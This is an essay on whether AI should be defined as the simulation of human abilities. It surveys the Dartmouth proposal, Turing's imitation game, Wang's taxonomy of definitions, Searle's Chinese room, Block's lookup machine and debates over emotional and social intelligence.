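# Should artificial intelligence be defined as the simulation of human abilities, and should emotional and social abilities count?

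## The question and the terms it needs

People often define artificial intelligence (AI) as the simulation by machines of abilities that count as intelligence in humans. Much of that wording goes back to the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the project on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every aspect of learning and "any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

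The conjecture is that every feature of intelligence can be described exactly and that a machine can then carry out the description. A single feature that could not be described exactly would therefore refute it. The conjecture leaves open what the features are, and even whether they have to be human ones. The proposers mention humans in the next sentence, where they say they want machines to improve themselves, use language, form concepts and abstractions, and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Together, the two sentences give roughly the definition that people still use.

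The proposers named seven topics for the summer. They wanted to learn how to program computers well, since they thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not machine capacity. They wanted to get a computer to use language, speculating that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules. They also planned to work on networks of artificial neurons that could form concepts, a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, machines that improve themselves, and ways of forming abstractions from sensory and other data. The last topic was creativity, which they guessed might be orderly thinking with some randomness, guided by intuition.

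This list leaves out emotion and other people, and it barely includes physical action. The theory of calculation was to start from well-defined problems, where a machine can check whether a proposed answer is valid. Repairing a friendship and choosing a career are not well-defined in this sense.

The linguist Emily Bender reads the proposal as a sales pitch. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that McCarthy needed a label that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to funders and set the group apart from Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics. She also argues that by calling its premise a "conjecture", the group avoided having to support it or define its terms. Her point about definitions holds, because the proposal doesn't define intelligence. Her point about the word "conjecture" is weaker, since researchers also use it for claims they mean to test.

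### Turing's substitute for a definition

Five years before the Dartmouth proposal, the British mathematician Alan Turing tried to manage without a definition. He thought "can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, because anyone who tried to settle it by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would end up taking an opinion poll. His imitation game replaced it with a question that an experiment could answer, though popular accounts such as Science News Explores' *Can computers think?* present the game as a way to answer the original question. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. (In the version now known as the Turing test,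 the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.) The typed messages kept looks, voice and physical skill out of the result.

Turing also forecast that by the end of the twentieth century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People still dispute such claims, now about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) describes three camps. People in the first believe that these models have passed the Turing test and infer that they show signs of thinking. Those in the second accept that the models have passed but reject the inference, and those in the third deny that they have passed. A better-run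 test would not settle the dispute between the first two camps, because they could agree about every transcript and still disagree about whether the models are intelligent.

### A field, a class of systems and a goal

Some of the disagreement is about the word "AI", which people use for a research field, a class of systems and a goal. A definition that suits one can be useless for another.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) defines AI as the part of computer science that investigates how much of cognition, if any, is computable. This is a good candidate for defining the research field. It turns the Dartmouth conjecture into an open question, and a negative answer would still be a finding of AI research. But the definition doesn't help decide which systems count as AI. A program that matches photographs of the same person is a product and doesn't investigate anything, so a buyer or inspector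 couldn't use Rapaport's definition to tell whether it is AI.

The systems called artificial intelligence vary widely. Bender lists programs that calculate the shape of a protein, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend purchases, and generate text or pictures. Bender says these are separate systems built for different purposes, and that a common name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. That is right about the protein and chess programs, but less accurate for a language model that one company offers for translation, programming and mathematics.

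A definition of artificial intelligence has to separate AI systems from other machines, and legislators need one that does. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, by the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026), treats AI as a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour. Its examples include the abacus, which took over from mental arithmetic, and the alarm clock, which took over from the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake others for work. The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to ask whether a technology displaces, enhances or replaces human cognitive work. It is too broad for legislators or testing laboratories, because it also covers abacuses and alarm clocks.

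The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ on how broad those abilities must be and what level they must reach. Bender asks whether a system is AI if it can do something that previously only people could do, or only if it can do anything people can do. The first definition suits the class of systems, but chess programs met it decades ago, so it is too weak to define the goal. The second is strong enough for the goal, but using it to define the class would exclude chess programs and nearly everything else on Bender's list.

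Even people who use the term to mean the goal disagree about whether anyone has reached it. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Much of that argument depends on which standards count as reasonable, and the rest of the dispute is largely about the same question.

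### What AI can do, and what five experts made of it

By late 2026, AI systems can write software, forecast the weather faster and sometimes more accurately than conventional methods, and do mathematics that no person has yet been able to do. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recounts that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, only three years after the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. The same kind of system can still answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* takes its title from this unevenness.

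These results have not settled the argument about intelligence. In September 2026 the journalist Sara Talpos asked five experts, for the magazine *Undark*, what the "I" in AI means. Four of the answers, which *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026) summarised for Russian readers, show the range of opinion. Bender sees no convincing sign of thought in language models and thinks readers supply the meaning themselves, because people habitually take coherent text as evidence of a mind behind it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers too readily separate reasoning from acting in the physical world and dealing with other people. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to surrounding conditions, and thinks current systems already do both. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that there is any single ability called intelligence.

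In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) finds the interviews well informed but incomplete. He observes that most of the experts take human and machine intelligence to be fundamentally different without showing what makes them so. Bender, for example, says that people attach meaning to words, but Downes suspects that nobody knows how they do it. He regards human and machine intelligence as fundamentally the same. His complaint has some force, because a difference has to be described before anyone can test for it.

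### Five questions inside the dispute

The four answers are hard to compare because they address different questions. The five questions at issue are whether humans are the standard, whether simulation is enough, how many abilities count, whether emotional and social abilities are among them, and whether intelligence requires coping with uncertainty and interacting with the world. A person can answer any one of these and stay undecided on the others. In Turing's game, for instance, human performance is the standard and outward behaviour is the evidence, and someone could accept either idea without the other.

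A *human-standard definition* measures intelligence by human abilities. Anandkumar rejects this as too narrow, and points to models of the weather and of interacting atoms, which find complex patterns in nature without resembling a human thinker. Bender dislikes the human standard because intelligence is ill-defined even in people, so appealing to it explains nothing. If humans are the standard, a machine's score means little without a *human baseline*, the scores of a sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. A weather model needs no such baseline because its makers can compare its forecasts with the actual weather.

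Whether simulation is enough depends partly on what the word means. *Simulation* here means reproducing something's behaviour or its inner steps, which may or may not reproduce the thing itself. Simulating a storm produces no rain, but simulating addition produces a real sum, and people disagree about which of these thinking resembles. The physicist Roger Penrose prefers the name "artificial cleverness" because, he argues, AI mimics the output of intelligence without the insight beneath it. Meyer (2026), in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, counters that critics who say "it does not understand" really mean "unlike me, it does not understand". In Long Now's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objects to critics for whom nothing a model does could ever count in its favour. That objection applies to only some critics, since someone who requires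 the right inner steps can say what evidence would change their mind. They would want testers to examine how a system arrives at its answers, for example by rewording the questions, whereas someone who thinks behaviour is enough would only need the answers marked.

Psychologists have a statistical reason to treat intelligence as one ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the factor that accounts for this pattern is called the *general factor*, or *g*. Gopnik doubts that intelligence is one thing, because some abilities get in each other's way. For example, wanting to get a particular result quickly makes it harder to explore something with no obvious use. Arnold (2026) reports in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* that the philosopher Tim Crane also finds the idea of intelligence problematic and thinks AI makers take it too narrowly. In the Santa Fe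 Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks", whereas AI companies break it down into small tasks. If Gopnik is right, an evaluator should publish separate scores, because in a total, brilliance at mathematics could hide a failure elsewhere.

Someone could want that profile to include many abilities and still leave out emotional and social ones. *Emotional intelligence* is the ability to perceive, understand, use and manage emotions, measured by tasks rather than self-report. *Social cognition* means interpreting social information and responding suitably in social situations. It includes *theory of mind*, which is working out what others believe, want or intend. None of these definitions requires a system to feel anything, so a person can count these abilities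 as intelligence and still hold that no machine has emotions. Mitchell gives the example of someone who cannot repair a broken car but gets it working by finding a good mechanic, explaining the fault and coming to an arrangement. Mitchell judges that current systems are noticeably worse than people at such social tasks. An evaluator who counts these tasks as part of intelligence has to build tests for them. Because a multiple-choice test about feelings might only measure reading, the evaluator also has to show that the tests have *construct validity*, meaning that they measure the ability they are named after.

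The remaining question is more about conditions than subject matter. The possible outcomes and their odds are known under *risk*, as in roulette, but not under *uncertainty*. Interacting with the world is one way to cope with uncertainty, because it produces new information. Gopnik gives the example of a small child who spends hours dropping objects and opening boxes just to see what happens. In Mitchell's example, a dishwasher is broken, and ChatGPT can explain the repair in detail and tell the owner to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look the machine over, compare it with the instructions and probably work out which one they meant. It is less clear that ChatGPT could apply its own advice in an unfamiliar kitchen. A tester who marked only the written instructions would give it full credit without finding out whether it could.

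## Arguments over whether human abilities should set the standard, and whether simulating them is enough

The phrase "simulating intelligence" has three common readings, and a tester who gives ChatGPT full marks for correct repair instructions has already chosen among them. The *process reading* requires a machine to go through the same inner steps as a person. The *behaviour reading* requires it to act as a person would, whatever goes on inside. The *task reading* requires it to do things that take intelligence when people do them, by any method that works.

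A chess program that examines millions of positions a second simulates intelligence on the task reading. It fails the process reading, because no person plays that way, and probably fails the behaviour reading, because it seldom blunders as people do. Each reading also calls for different evidence. A tester would check the process by comparing the program's intermediate steps and typical errors with those of people, the behaviour by finding out whether judges can tell its games from a person's, and the task just by counting wins.

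Researchers have defined AI in more than one of these ways. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, who took the task reading in 1968 when he defined AI as getting machines to do what would take intelligence "if done by men". Rapaport also quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who in 1977 wanted to use programs to cast light on intelligence in general and human thought in particular. The process matters for the part of her aim that concerns human thought, because a program that reaches the right answer in a way humans don't reveals little about how humans think.

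### Two ways of sorting the definitions

In their widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether it is done humanly or rationally. Thinking humanly means reproducing human thought processes, and acting humanly means behaving like a person, as in Turing's game. Thinking rationally means reasoning by correct rules, such as those of logic. Acting rationally means doing whatever best serves the system's goals, given the information it has.

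The human and rational standards require different behavior even in long multiplication. A machine that acts humanly should take a while to multiply two seven-digit numbers and sometimes get the answer wrong, while one that acts rationally should give the right answer at once. An evaluator who prefers the rational standard doesn't need a sample of people, but does need to state the goal and work out what the best action would have been, which is easy for multiplication and very hard for running a school.

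In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) sorts the definitions more finely. Wang describes any agent by what it perceives (*P*), its internal states (*S*) and what it does (*A*). A definition of AI states which of these must be similar in a computer (*C*) and a human (*H*). In the table, lowercase letters stand for a single problem, solution or ability, and capital letters stand for a whole history.

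| Kind of definition | What has to be similar | Main objection that Wang reports |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions: $P_C \approx P_H$, $S_C \approx S_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$ | It turns AI into brain modelling and excludes other designs |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions: $P_C \approx P_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$ | Human behaviour also depends on human biology and culture |
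| Capability | Particular problems and their solutions: $p_C \approx p_H$, $a_C \approx a_H$ | Nobody has a principled way to say which problems need intelligence |
| Function | How one ability turns a problem into a solution: $f_C \approx f_H$ | Researchers build each ability separately, and the pieces don't fit together |
| Principle | How a whole history of inputs leads to a whole history of actions: $F_C \approx F_H$ | Intelligence may be too varied for one principle to cover |

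The behaviour reading matches Wang's behaviour definitions, and the task reading matches his capability definitions. The process reading is close to his structure definitions but less strict, since a program could follow the steps of human reasoning without copying a brain. Wang prefers a definition by principle and proposes that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

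Wang thinks it is a mistake to assume, as many people do, that these approaches are parts of one whole that researchers can put together later. Wang compares them to views of a mountain that looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. A system that succeeds by one definition may fail by another. Even an accurate simulation of a human brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a body and on experience. High exam marks show capability, but they are weak evidence that a system thinks as people do.

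### How the simulation definition does on Wang's four criteria

Wang takes four criteria for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up before defining probability. A definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. Wang applies them to *working definitions*, which researchers adopt to set themselves a goal, rather than to dictionary definitions, which record how people use a word. All four are matters of degree, and researchers who weight them differently will choose different definitions.

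The definition of AI as the simulation of human abilities partly fits common usage. Wang accepts that the concept of intelligence began with people, and that a definition that didn't fit a normal person would be about something else. But people also speak of intelligence in animals, in groups and in possible aliens. The process and behaviour readings fit this wider usage poorly because they exclude a machine that reasons well in an unhuman way, while the task reading includes it.

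The definition's worst feature is its boundary, which falls in a different place under each reading. The wording doesn't make clear which reading to use, or who decides what counts as intelligence in people. Multiplying large numbers in one's head usually counts, so a pocket calculator is AI on the task reading, yet Wang observes that most people don't consider an arithmetic program intelligent. Some researchers try to fix this by limiting AI to problems that only human minds can solve. AI then becomes, in a well-known phrase, "whatever hasn't been done yet", because each problem drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it.

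The simulation definition has a mixed record on fruitfulness. Rapaport points out that Turing arrived at his mathematical model of a computer by analysing how a person solves a problem and then devising a procedure that does the same thing in the same way. Simulating a human activity is therefore part of the origin of computer science. But Wang also expects a working definition to help builders choose which human features to reproduce and which to leave out. The simulation definition does not help them decide whether a machine should forget things, get bored or want to be liked.

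The definition is simple, partly because it leaves the difficult task of describing human intelligence to psychologists. It is therefore adequate for introducing the subject to a newcomer but too loose for a law or a test. An evaluator could make it much more precise by stating which reading applies and listing the abilities.

### Reasons to keep people as the standard

People are the one example of intelligence that everyone accepts. Anyone who gives up the human standard still needs a list of abilities, and tends to take it from people anyway. AI textbooks, for example, have chapters on reasoning, learning, planning and communicating, functions that Wang notes were first identified in the human mind.

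A human standard also makes claims about machine intelligence testable, because a tester can compare a machine with people without first settling what intelligence is. Measuring intelligence in general requires a theory of it, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

Human abilities are also a practical standard, because people designed most workplaces, tools and procedures for other people, and a machine working in them has to cope with what human workers cope with. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Wang objects that this doesn't explain why these jobs need intelligence and other problems don't. That is a good objection to the employment test as a definition, but it doesn't weaken the test as a measure of how AI could affect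 employment. The test would also include social abilities without any argument about the meaning of "intelligence", because nurses, teachers and salespeople spend much of their day dealing with other people.

Rapaport defends a definition close to the Dartmouth one but without the human standard. He would rename AI "computational cognition" and have it study the computability of cognition, "human or otherwise". His list of cognitive states and processes includes belief, consciousness, emotion, language, learning, memory, perception, planning and reasoning. On his account, a process is computable if some algorithm gives the same outputs as the process for the same inputs. People and animals need not use that algorithm, so AI could succeed completely without copying their inner steps.

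Wang objects that definitions of this kind use words such as "cognition", which are as vague as "intelligence". Rapaport answers that making each item on the list precise is part of AI's job. That is a fair answer for a research programme, which can start from a rough list, but it doesn't help a tester who needs to know now what to count as emotion. Wang also objects that researchers might solve each ability separately without producing a unified mind. Rapaport replies that separate modules with a central coordinator might be enough, and that fragmentation has not seriously held back mathematics or physics.

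Less convincingly, Rapaport also thinks that Minsky's definition loses nothing if "if done by men" is deleted. Without those words, AI is the science of making machines do things that require intelligence, and the reader cannot tell which things those are. Rapaport's definition may not need humans as the standard, but the list of such things still comes mostly from what humans do.

### Reasons to give up the human standard

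A well-known argument against measuring machines by people is a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. French (1990) imagines a Nordic island whose inhabitants know of only one flying animal, the seagull. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a tossed pebble does that; staying aloft, because clouds do; and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They then invent the Seagull Test, in which they track a real seagull and a candidate machine on two radar screens and run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine can fly.

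Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test. French concludes that it tests only for flight like a Nordic seagull's, and that the Turing test likewise tests only for human intelligence.

The islanders defend the Seagull Test by saying that passing it is *sufficient* for flight but not *necessary*, so something that fails might still fly. Turing took the same view of his own game, and French agrees that any machine that passed it would be intelligent. The parable therefore counts against people who treat resemblance to humans as necessary for intelligence, or as the goal for developers. Hayes's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* went further and called adherence to Turing's vision "actively harmful" to the field.

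French also predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because it would need to have experienced the world as people do. He proposed asking the candidates to rate made-up words as names. "Flugly" sounds plausible as a child's name for a teddy bear but not as the surname of a glamorous film star, and people's answers draw on thousands of unconscious associations. But *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) showed how a computer without a body could answer questions of this type. Language models, which learn from text written by people who have that experience, make the prediction look even weaker. French's parable holds even if his prediction is wrong, because a machine that couldn't rate these names as people do could still be a brilliant mathematician.

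Ordinary usage may already be moving away from the human standard. In 1936 Turing used "computer" only for people who calculated, but by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. Rapaport suggests that "think" could also widen to cover machines, as "fly" has.

Some programs have abilities that humans lack, so there is no human ability to simulate. Nobody can work out a protein's shape in their head from its amino acid sequence, or forecast next week's weather by picturing the whole atmosphere, as Anandkumar's models in effect do. Minsky's wording could still cover such programs, because a person who did these things would presumably need intelligence. But no one can do them, so there is no human baseline, and a tester has to compare a protein's predicted shape with its measured shape instead.

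Bender denies that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies, and her argument matters for evaluation mainly because of what she says about generality. A system can generalise by working on data beyond what its developers used. A type of algorithm can be general because developers can train it for many tasks, though each resulting system is a specialist. Or researchers can aim for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. Bender argues that developers have passed off large datasets and long lists of subtasks as evidence of generality, leading to unsupported claims about "visual understanding" and "language understanding". She recommends defining the specific technology under discussion, which is good advice for evaluators whether or not "AI" is a coherent category. She also traces the idea of a single number for a person's cognitive abilities to race science. That history is a reason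 to distrust such a number, but it doesn't rule out comparing machines with people on particular tasks.

Guest defines AI as a relationship between people and technology, which includes people in the definition without making their performance the standard. In her example, a calculator harms a child who hasn't yet learned to add, because the child can now avoid learning. It saves time for an adult who can already add, without reducing the adult's skill. Testing the calculator alone could not reveal this difference. If Guest is right, evaluators should also test users, including what they can do when they no longer have the tool.

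Guest also objects that psychological experiments on neural networks assume what they ought to prove, that a network's psychological standing is comparable to a living creature's. This is a sound warning against treating a human-level score as proof of a human-like mind. It applies less to an employer who compares the scores only to decide whether a machine can do a job.

In his interview with Arnold, Tim Crane calls intelligence an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. To say that someone thought or acted intelligently is to judge how well they did it. He rejects the idea that intelligence has a hidden nature for scientists to discover and engineers to copy. He counts skill in dealing with people as one kind of intelligence and regards the restriction to IQ-style tests as a "narrow stipulation". He also denies that any single scale could rank people, machines and animals, from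 a bacterium to a philosopher. French, by contrast, treats intelligence as a continuum on which spiders have a little, dogs have more and adult humans have more still.

Crane concludes that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, isn't even a coherent idea. This doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale for intelligence, because a system that did better than another at every cognitive task would be superior on any reasonable way of combining the results. The lack of a scale matters when each is better at something, as with a machine that excels at proofs and a nurse who excels at calming patients. A tester who ranks those two has to decide how much each ability is worth.

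These arguments still allow a modest version of the human standard. A Stanford study panel wrote in 2016 that for AI, matching a human ability is "only a sufficient condition, not a necessary one". Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, objects that the panel put calculators and brains on one spectrum of intelligence without considering what kind of thing each is. The panel could reply that it meant to describe only function. But that reply depends on the claim that matching human performance is sufficient, which two famous thought experiments challenge.

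### Searle's room and the simulated fire

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepts "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but rejects "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. One program of the time could answer questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, it could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story didn't say so.

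Searle imagines himself locked in a room with writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He also has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

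Defenders of strong AI often reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that any understanding inside the man would have to be his, and that he would know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes critics who deny that he would have to know.

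Other critics object to Searle's premise that programs are symbols without meaning. A program on a shelf can't do anything, but a computer running one is a physical system with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are only symbols, symbols aren't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows a gap in the argument, since a running program might have properties that the written program lacks, but it doesn't settle whether understanding is one of them.

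Searle's most quoted point is that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The usual reply is that understanding may be more like addition, since a computer that simulates addition does add.

Searle answers this too, saying that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 prints "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4, because its symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes even a computer's calculation as only "as-if calculation" on the view that computers merely simulate thought. But Searle himself grants that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities". He denies that it has *intentionality*, the property by which thoughts are about things in the world. This is a large concession, because the capacity is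 enough for a shopkeeper who wants to know whether a machine can add, and for a tester whose only question is what the machine can do.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argues against behavioural definitions of intelligence without relying on claims about meaning. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he considers a generous version of Turing's idea, which defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but that he thinks is plainly unintelligent.

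English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would have said. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence from one of them. The machine's replies always make sense, but it only looks them up. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

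No one could build a machine that looks up whole conversations. If only ten different words could come next at each point, a conversation of a hundred words would have 10<sup>100</sup> versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The machine is still a counterexample to the definition, which is supposed to hold for any possible system. But testers can be reassured that a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

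Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. A system can meet this condition without thinking as humans do, because his example rules out only one way of producing replies. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they turned out to think by quite different mechanisms from ours.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this. If so, intelligence could still be defined by behaviour, but the definition would have to require more than that each reply is sensible.

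In another of Block's examples, which is closer to ordinary testing, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters chose the moves. An AI system trained on a test's questions and answers is in a similar position, perhaps without its developers' knowledge. New questions would expose a system that had memorised the old ones. A solution to a previously unsolved problem, such as the Navier–Stokes result, can't have been copied in this way, because there was no earlier answer.

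### Which abilities survive simulation

Searle wrote that "love and pain are neither harder nor easier than cognition", and thought that a simulation duplicated none of them. It makes more sense to ask separately what each ability consists of.

The reply from arithmetic is strong for problem-solving. A proof that passes every check is a proof, and a forecast that comes true was a good one, however the system produced it. Block's example adds a condition for crediting the machine with the intelligence: it must not have copied the solution from someone else, although a copied proof is still a proof.

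It is harder to say whether simulating language understanding is enough, because "understanding" can mean different things. In one sense, a system understands a story if it can reliably answer new questions about it, infer what it leaves unsaid and notice when a sentence is ambiguous. But correct answers don't show whether the system has what Searle has when he reads English and lacks when he looks at Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with requiring this stricter sense. If a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand it, no test could detect what was missing, and the missing ingredient would make no difference to what people use language for.

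Simulation is enough for some emotional abilities but not for others. Working out that the writer of a curt message is hurt and choosing a reply that will calm the writer down are both problems with better and worse answers, and a tester can see whether the reply works. A successful simulation of these abilities is as good as the real thing, or nearly so, for the same reason that a simulated sum is as good as a real one.

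The reply is much weaker when applied to feeling an emotion. Grief, unlike addition, requires more than the right output, because part of grief is how it feels to the person who has it. In this respect, it seems closer to Searle's example of fire. This doesn't prove that no machine could feel. Searle holds that only something with the causal powers of a brain could have mental states, which leaves open which other machines might have those powers. Rapaport, who includes both emotion and consciousness in cognition, allows that the felt quality of experience may be the exception to his claim that cognition is computable. Neither position gives a tester a way to infer feeling from a score, so full marks for writing tactful condolence letters would not be evidence that a system felt sorry.

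## Definitions that rest on coping with uncertainty and acting in the world

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence by how a system copes with a shortage of time or information. A machine can face such shortages without resembling a person, so the same definition could apply to people, animals and programs. These researchers still have to decide how much knowledge a system may start with, what resources it may use to find an answer, and how much a correct answer matters.

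### Wang's definition and the sorting program

Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory that the procedure takes.

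Wang arrived at this by contrasting the mind with ordinary computation. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies the right output for each valid input, finds an algorithm that produces those outputs, and runs it. This doesn't work if nobody can specify the right outputs, if the system has no algorithm, or if the algorithm would take too long. Nobody can specify the right outputs for bringing up a child, for example, and a traveller would never finish comparing every possible order for visiting fifty towns. People cope with such problems anyway, and Wang thinks this ability is intelligence.

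"Insufficient" requires a system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. An emergency nurse meets all three conditions. The nurse is finite, with limited attention to divide among patients. The work happens in real time, because new patients arrive while the nurse is busy and the right treatment is useless if it comes too late. The work is open, because a patient may have any complaint, including one the nurse has never seen. Wang allows limits on the form of a task, such as the languages a system can read, but not on its content.

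A program that alphabetizes names doesn't meet this definition. It has a procedure that always works and enough time for any list its makers had in mind. If someone gives it a list that is far too long, it keeps running without rationing its time. It can't handle a question about whose names they are. It also doesn't adapt, since it sorts the millionth list exactly as it sorted the first. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers.

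An unintelligent system can therefore be the better choice. In an environment that never changes, a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient. If the environment is completely unpredictable, neither a fixed program nor an adaptive one works. Intelligence is most useful between these extremes, where the environment changes slowly enough for a system to learn from what has happened.

Wang's condition is stricter than the *bounded rationality* of the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people make reasonable choices within limits of time and information. A system with bounded rationality could limit itself to tasks it can handle, but Wang's openness condition rules this out.

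Wang also restricts adaptation to changes within the lifetime of a single system, which excludes evolution. He uses the word for the attempt, not the outcome, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future differs from the past and the adjustment makes things worse. This stops luck from counting as intelligence, but it makes testing harder, because testers can easily see whether a system succeeded but would need to know what it had experienced to judge whether its adjustment was sensible.

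Psychologists' definitions seldom mention insufficient knowledge because psychologists mostly study differences between people, and everyone is short of knowledge and time. Wang argues that definitions need to state this condition when computers are compared too. He rejects IQ tests for computers for a related reason. People have fairly similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems is probably a better learner. But a developer can build a program that does well on an IQ test and can't learn anything else.

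A language model comes much closer to meeting the definition than a sorting program. It accepts almost any typed request, including ones its developers never thought of, and it can use what it learned earlier in a conversation. But developers usually stop changing a model's internal settings when training ends. After that, it adapts only through the conversation and any notes it can keep.

### The replies of 2020

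In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of replies to Wang. Rapaport objected that Wang defines intelligence rather than AI, and that the definition is really a theory of what intelligence is. A theory can be wrong, and an intelligent creature that never had to cope with insufficient knowledge would refute this one. But someone who treated Wang's sentence as a definition could simply deny that the creature was intelligent.

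Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that the ability to cope with missing knowledge is a key sign of intelligence, and that thriving alone isn't enough. Nematode worms thrive on simple strategies because their goals are simple and their surroundings stable, and Crosby and Shevlin call such creatures "Resilient Idiots". But they think Wang's definition risks excluding two types of intelligent system.

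Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert" as having so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs out of either. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, polarised light on overcast days, and tracking its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" copes badly with uncertainty but does something very impressive. They imagine a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even manuscript paper. They add that most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few could feed themselves or treat an injury without other people's knowledge and tools. That dependence allowed people to specialise, and so to develop fields such as quantum mechanics and aeronautical engineering.

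Crosby and Shevlin would keep uncertainty as the unifying theme but give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it does them. Their example of the bee is weaker than their example of the composer. Evolution supplied much of the bee's navigational equipment, which Wang would class as instinct, so the bee refutes him only if one already considers its navigation intelligent. In the composer's case, Wang could answer that no fixed procedure produces a good symphony, so composing is a way of adapting with insufficient knowledge. But then a system could be intelligent in one narrow area, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that it be open to any task.

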